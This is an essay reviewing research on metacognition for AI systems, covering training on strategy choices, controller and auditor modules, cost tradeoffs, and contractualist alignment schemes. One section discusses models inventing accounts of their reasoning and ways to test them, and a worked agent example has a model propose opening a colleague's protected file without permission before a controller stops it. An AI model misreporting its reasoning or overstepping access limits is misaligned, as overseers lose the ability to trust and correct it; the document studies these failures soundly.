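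Conway-Smith takes a position in between. He regards metacognitive processes as innate but says people must deliberately cultivate them for these processes to reach their full capacity. AI systems have no innate base, so he concludes that engineers must build one explicitly.

| Account | What people inherit | What people learn | What this would suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Most metacognitive abilities | Most object-level strategies | Special training or a new architecture for metacognition |
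| Heyes and colleagues | Perhaps implicit metacognition | Explicit metacognition, from other people | Instruction and feedback, as for a pupil |
| Conway-Smith | A basic capacity | Skill, through practice | An engineered base, followed by practice |

These accounts don't establish what an AI system needs, because a machine may be able to learn from data what people inherit. Johnson and colleagues suggest that training might never give current models human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language would teach a squirrel to talk. But language models did learn to produce language from exposure, without humans' evolutionary history. The small model that learned to check its results and backtrack in the game Countdown also did so from examples alone, without a new architecture.

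Johnson and colleagues make a more direct argument about architecture. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time. Within each step, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the text so far without explicitly planning ahead. They concede that models do some planning, for example when they rhyme. A model also takes in its earlier output before each new word, so a later step can correct an earlier one. The argument is a good reason to try other architectures, but not to assume that training will fail.

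People may learn explicit metacognition from each other, as when parents and teachers correct a child's judgments about what she knows. A model trained on human writing can learn when people use phrases like "I'm not sure" without learning which of its own states should prompt them. It presumably also needs feedback on its own answers, like the training that made ten models much better at predicting their own accuracy.

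### Teaching when to use a strategy, and how

The danger that a model will merely imitate wise decisions arises because developers typically score its outputs, not the reasoning that led to them. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 family disputes, with these invented results:

| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable strategy | 40 | 10 |
| Unsuitable strategy | 30 | 20 |

If developers reward good advice, they reward 70 attempts, including 30 in which the model used an unsuitable strategy. In one of these, it might have recommended an equal split without considering the facts, which happened to be good advice because both children had a fair claim. Training would strengthen this habit along with the good ones, and the habit would produce bad advice if one child had forged a signature.

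Johnson and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to train the model in two steps. Developers would first reward it for identifying the right strategy in each case, such as recognising that it has heard only one side and should be intellectually humble. They would then train it to carry out that strategy well, for instance by asking Willa a question whose answer could change the advice.

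The other proposal is to have the model produce a metacognitive strategy and an answer, and to reward it only when both are right. In the example, the model would be rewarded for 40 attempts instead of 70, and the lucky equal splits would earn nothing. This has an advantage over the two-step method, because a model that learns to name strategies in one exercise and use them in another might never connect the two.

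However, if developers reward only the right pair, the model also gets no reward for the 10 attempts in which it chose a suitable strategy but the advice turned out badly. Good decisions often have bad results in uncertain situations, so developers would be discouraging some of the behaviour they want. They could avoid this by judging the advice on the information available to the model at the time.

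Both methods also require someone to decide which strategy is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's choices with what a wise person would do, or judging how acceptable its explanations are. The comparison requires agreement about who is wise, and judging explanations may reward those that merely sound good.

Conway-Smith's account of how explicit instructions become automatic suggests a third stage. A developer could first have a model write out its choice of strategy, then later reward it for choosing well without writing the choice out. The model would still have to adapt its choices to new cases, because in his theory flexibility distinguishes a skill from a rigid habit. Dropping the written step would save computation, but developers would lose text they could check for mistakes.

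### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Training on pairs works only if the strategy a model names is the one it uses. Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that models often make up an account of their reasoning instead of reporting it. A model could decide on an equal split by habit and then write that it had weighed both children's interests. If developers reward the written account, they may improve it without changing how the model decides.

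Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, notes that people, too, have very limited access to the processes behind their behaviour, and that their reports of their own intentions can be very inaccurate. He thinks they partly make up for this by discussing their reasons with others. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, distinguish one system of metacognition for controlling one's own thinking from another for sharing information with other people. If AI systems have the same division, a model could regulate itself well but explain itself badly, or the reverse.

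Johnson and colleagues consider two views of how people explain their own actions. In the first view, people can observe some of their own thinking, so training could make a model's reports about its thinking more accurate. In the second, the mind has no hidden reasons to observe, and people infer a plausible story from what they did. If so, developers could hope only for useful stories. Such stories can still improve later decisions, because people who give a reason publicly are under some pressure to act on it next time.

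Developers can use pairs of cases that differ in one fact to test a model's stated reasons as well as its choice of strategy. If a model says it recommended an equal split because both children had contributed equally, developers could repeat the case with unequal contributions. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one. This takes more work than reading an explanation, and it tests only the reasons that developers think to check. Researchers are also trying to monitor a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model says.

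### A controller and an outcome check

Developers could also build metacognition as a separate part of the system. Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is needed because strategies can conflict, citing Nelson and Narens as well as Karlan and Allen's *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (2024). They suggest a controller module that chooses among strategies, and an "auditor" trained to criticise the result before the system acts on it.

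Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, set out what such parts have to do. In simplified form, their scheme is

intermediate result → signal → action → changed state

An intermediate result, such as a draft, a piece of evidence or an estimate of uncertainty, becomes metacognitive only when the system uses it to judge how its work is going and to choose an action, such as searching for evidence or declining to answer. A model that prints "60% confident" and then carries on as before is monitoring its work but not controlling it. In stronger cases of metacognitive control, the outcome of the chosen action also changes how the system behaves later.

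Suppose Mara asks an AI agent to finish a grant application that is due at midnight. The current budget is in a protected file that belongs to her colleague Tom, who is on a flight. The agent can open the file, but Tom has not given permission. The case is adapted from one that Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe. A system with a controller and an outcome check might handle it like this:

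1. The model proposes to open the file and copy the budget, since this would complete the task.
2. The controller detects a conflict between completing the task and the rule against opening other people's protected files, so it stops the action.
3. It searches for missing information and finds last year's budget in Mara's own documents. It also finds that the department's administrator has authority over the file.
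4. It compares the available strategies. Guessing that Tom would agree could expose private information, and giving up would miss the deadline. Asking the administrator takes a few minutes, so the controller selects that, with last year's budget as a fallback.
5. The administrator doesn't reply, and the model drafts the application with last year's figures.
6. The outcome check finds that the draft presents those figures as current. It returns the draft, and the model marks them as provisional and tells Mara why.

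The controller prevents the agent from using a bad method, while the outcome check catches misleading results that an acceptable method can still produce.

An auditor helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the model it checks. If a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases and an independent auditor misses one mistake in five, a serious mistake goes uncaught in 2% of cases. If the auditor is a copy of the same model, it may accept most of the model's mistakes, and the figure could be close to 10%.

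Metacognitive control also depends on the people around the system. Ji and colleagues say that a signal must reach someone who can understand it, lead to an action that fits the way people work, and leave a record that someone is responsible for. Mara's agent, for example, needs an administrator who answers messages. Ji and colleagues also discuss an automated system that refuses an applicant a loan. The system might calculate that a higher income would have changed the decision, but telling her to earn more is poor advice if she has no realistic way to do so. A system with good metacognition would decide whether to present, qualify, revise or withhold the recommendation.

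### When a controller is worth its cost

A controller uses computing power of its own. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, include this in the quantity that they think designers should minimise:

average of (loss + α × cost of the chosen mode) + β × overhead of the controller

The loss measures how bad the system's mistakes are, a mode is one way of handling a problem, and α and β set how much the costs count. Suppose a system receives 80 routine requests and 20 hard ones. A quick mode fails on 2% of the routine requests and 50% of the hard ones, and costs 0.1 per request. A thorough mode fails on 2% and 10%, and costs 1. Each failure costs 10, and the controller adds 0.2 per request. With α and β both set to 1, the totals for the 100 requests are:

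| Policy | Failures | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 116 | 10 | 126 |
| Always thorough | 36 | 100 | 136 |
| Controller that spots every hard request | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Controller that spots half of them | 76 | 39 | 115 |

Even the mediocre controller is worth using here. It would not be if nearly all requests were routine, because the system would then spend resources on a choice it rarely needed to make.

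Chuprov and colleagues answer two objections that apply to any such design. The first is that computing power will become so cheap that nobody needs to ration it. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty also makes a system more robust, and that saving resources benefits the environment. The second is that a system can generate several answers and then select the best one. They reply that this takes a lot of computing power and is often too slow for urgent decisions. Another difficulty, for a problem like Willa's, is that the system would need some way to recognise the best answer.

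Monitoring can also fail. In a simulation Chuprov and colleagues describe, a central server combined what 20 participants had learned about classifying retinal scans. Four had trained on false labels. In some rounds, two of the six methods the server used to filter contributions let some bad contributions through, and the shared model did worse. Chuprov and colleagues also note that a system can detect its errors accurately and still perform worse overall if it has nothing better to replace the answers it rejects. A controller therefore needs good object-level strategies to switch to.

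The two position papers give Johnson and colleagues little independent support. Grossmann and Karimi, who wrote the paper on self-governance with one coauthor, also worked on the article about wise machines. Chuprov and colleagues are more independent, but they mainly want AI systems to use resources sensibly, which a system could do without balancing anyone's interests.

### Good strategies in place of right values

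AI alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its users intend. Johnson and colleagues point out that people disagree about values, for example about whether happiness or liberty matters more, and that today's values may look wrong to later generations. They propose aligning AI systems with good object-level and metacognitive strategies instead of the "right" values. Institutions such as governments and markets would then help reconcile the remaining differences, as they do among people.

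Their example of a suitable object-level strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the system does not take an action that risks harm according to one of several human norms. The system would use metacognition to regulate this strategy, learning what the conflicting norms are and guarding against overconfidence. Mara's agent follows this strategy if it leaves Tom's file closed because some people would consider opening it a violation of his privacy.

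Applied strictly, the strategy would stop a system from doing much at all. Suppose each norm has a 10% chance of objecting to a given action, independently of the others. Then

probability that at least one of *n* norms objects = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The probability is 65% with 10 norms and 88% with 20, so the system can do less as it learns about more perspectives. Its designers would have to make value judgments about which norms count and how serious a harm must be.

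Inaction can also cause harm. If a medical system detects a dangerous combination of drugs, sending a warning might reveal private information, but without a warning the patient might die. A system that withholds the warning treats harm through action as worse than harm through inaction. Many people disagree about that view, so a bias toward inaction is not neutral between values.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to choose strategies without a standard of value. We can't say that one strategy suits a problem better than another without saying what the strategy should achieve. Rational metareasoning, for example, needs a gain, and training on pairs needs a right answer. Leon, the dishonest financial adviser, is excellent at choosing strategies, but he uses them for a bad purpose.

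A weaker version of the proposal is easier to defend. People who disagree about happiness and liberty may still agree that an AI system should consult those affected, prefer reversible actions, and stay within its authority. These strategies also rest on values, but more widely shared ones. They leave room for people to change their minds, which is what Johnson and colleagues mainly want. Johnson and colleagues also hope that a system with wise metacognition will care more about the common good, as wiser people seem to. In people, however, this link may depend on a concern for others that a machine would not gain just by learning to manage strategies.

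### Rules and judgment in developers' methods

Developers already have to decide how much of a model's behaviour to fix in advance. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. Each company has also developed a method for training models to apply written guidance, and the two methods require judgment at different times.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written constitution and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. They then evaluate new answers against the constitution, use the results to build a reward model, and use the reward model to train the original model further. This process therefore settles most of how a principle applies before a user asks anything. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason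 about the user's request and the policy guidelines before it answers, so it can consider the particular case, but each answer takes extra computation.

Applying a fixed rule still requires some judgment. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A doctor driving her own car to an emergency might reasonably enter, while an ambulance driver on a social visit should not. A system has to know the purpose of the rule to apply it well. Levine and colleagues would have AI systems interpret such a rule as a shortcut to what the people affected would agree to.

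### A scheme for choosing between rules and deliberation

Levine and colleagues develop this idea into a scheme called resource-rational contractualism. It states a standard of value, which a proposal to rely on strategies alone does not. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept under fair conditions. Working out those terms often takes too much time and computation, so the scheme has an AI system choose among approximations that take less. It can ask the people concerned, simulate their negotiation, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that earlier agreements produced.

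The system should choose the mechanism *m* with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C

Here Δu₁ is how much the first person gains compared with having no agreement, and so on for all *N* people affected. The product is the economist John Nash's measure of a good bargain, and it favours agreements that benefit everyone over those that benefit only one side. *C* is the cost of using the mechanism. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

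| Mechanism | Routine case | Unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 6 − 3 = 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Ask everyone affected | 6 − 8 = −2 | 14 − 8 = 6 |

The rule is best in the routine case because deliberation would lead to the same result at a higher cost. In the unusual case, the rule does badly and simulating a negotiation is worth the effort. Asking would be the best choice in the unusual case if it cost 2 instead of 8, so Mara's agent should first try to reach someone with authority over the file.

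The formula has two weaknesses. First, if two people each lose from an arrangement, their losses multiply to a positive number, so the system must consider only arrangements that leave nobody worse off. Second, the balance between benefit and cost depends on the units. If Mara gains 3 and Tom gains 4, the product is 12. In units half the size, they gain 6 and 8, and the product is 48. The benefit quadruples, but the cost only doubles. With ten people, the benefit would grow 1,024-fold. The units do not affect which agreement is best, but they can affect whether the system calculates that finding it is worth the effort. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several possibilities, so a better version could keep the general idea.

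They also tested a simple form of the scheme on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy cases, following a common rule was right. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects. They told the models to answer without explicit reasoning, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

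All the methods were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following took little computation but was often wrong, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but produced the longest responses. Models that chose between the two methods fell between them in both accuracy and computation. They mostly applied rules to easy cases and negotiated more often in hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, appeared to gain most from being able to choose. Answering without explicit reasoning took by far the least computation and was reasonably accurate, though noticeably less so on the hard cases.

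This is good evidence that a short instruction can make a model vary its method with the problem, but weaker evidence that the model reached morally better answers. That is because the researchers decided the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone involved, the same question they told the models to ask when simulating a negotiation.

Levine and colleagues suggest training a model with rewards for both accuracy and efficiency, so that it learns when deliberation is worthwhile. They also propose debates in which each AI system represents one of the people affected and a human committee accepts or rejects the resulting agreement. Developers could then train a model on the accepted agreements, which would serve as precedents for later cases.

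A model trained mainly on cases like these could learn that an unusual story is a reason to break a rule. For example, Mara might falsely tell the agent that Tom had always let her use his files, and a simulated negotiation would then favour her. The rule against opening protected files is useful partly because it doesn't depend on whom the agent believes. A better set of test cases would include situations that look exceptional but where following the rule is still right.
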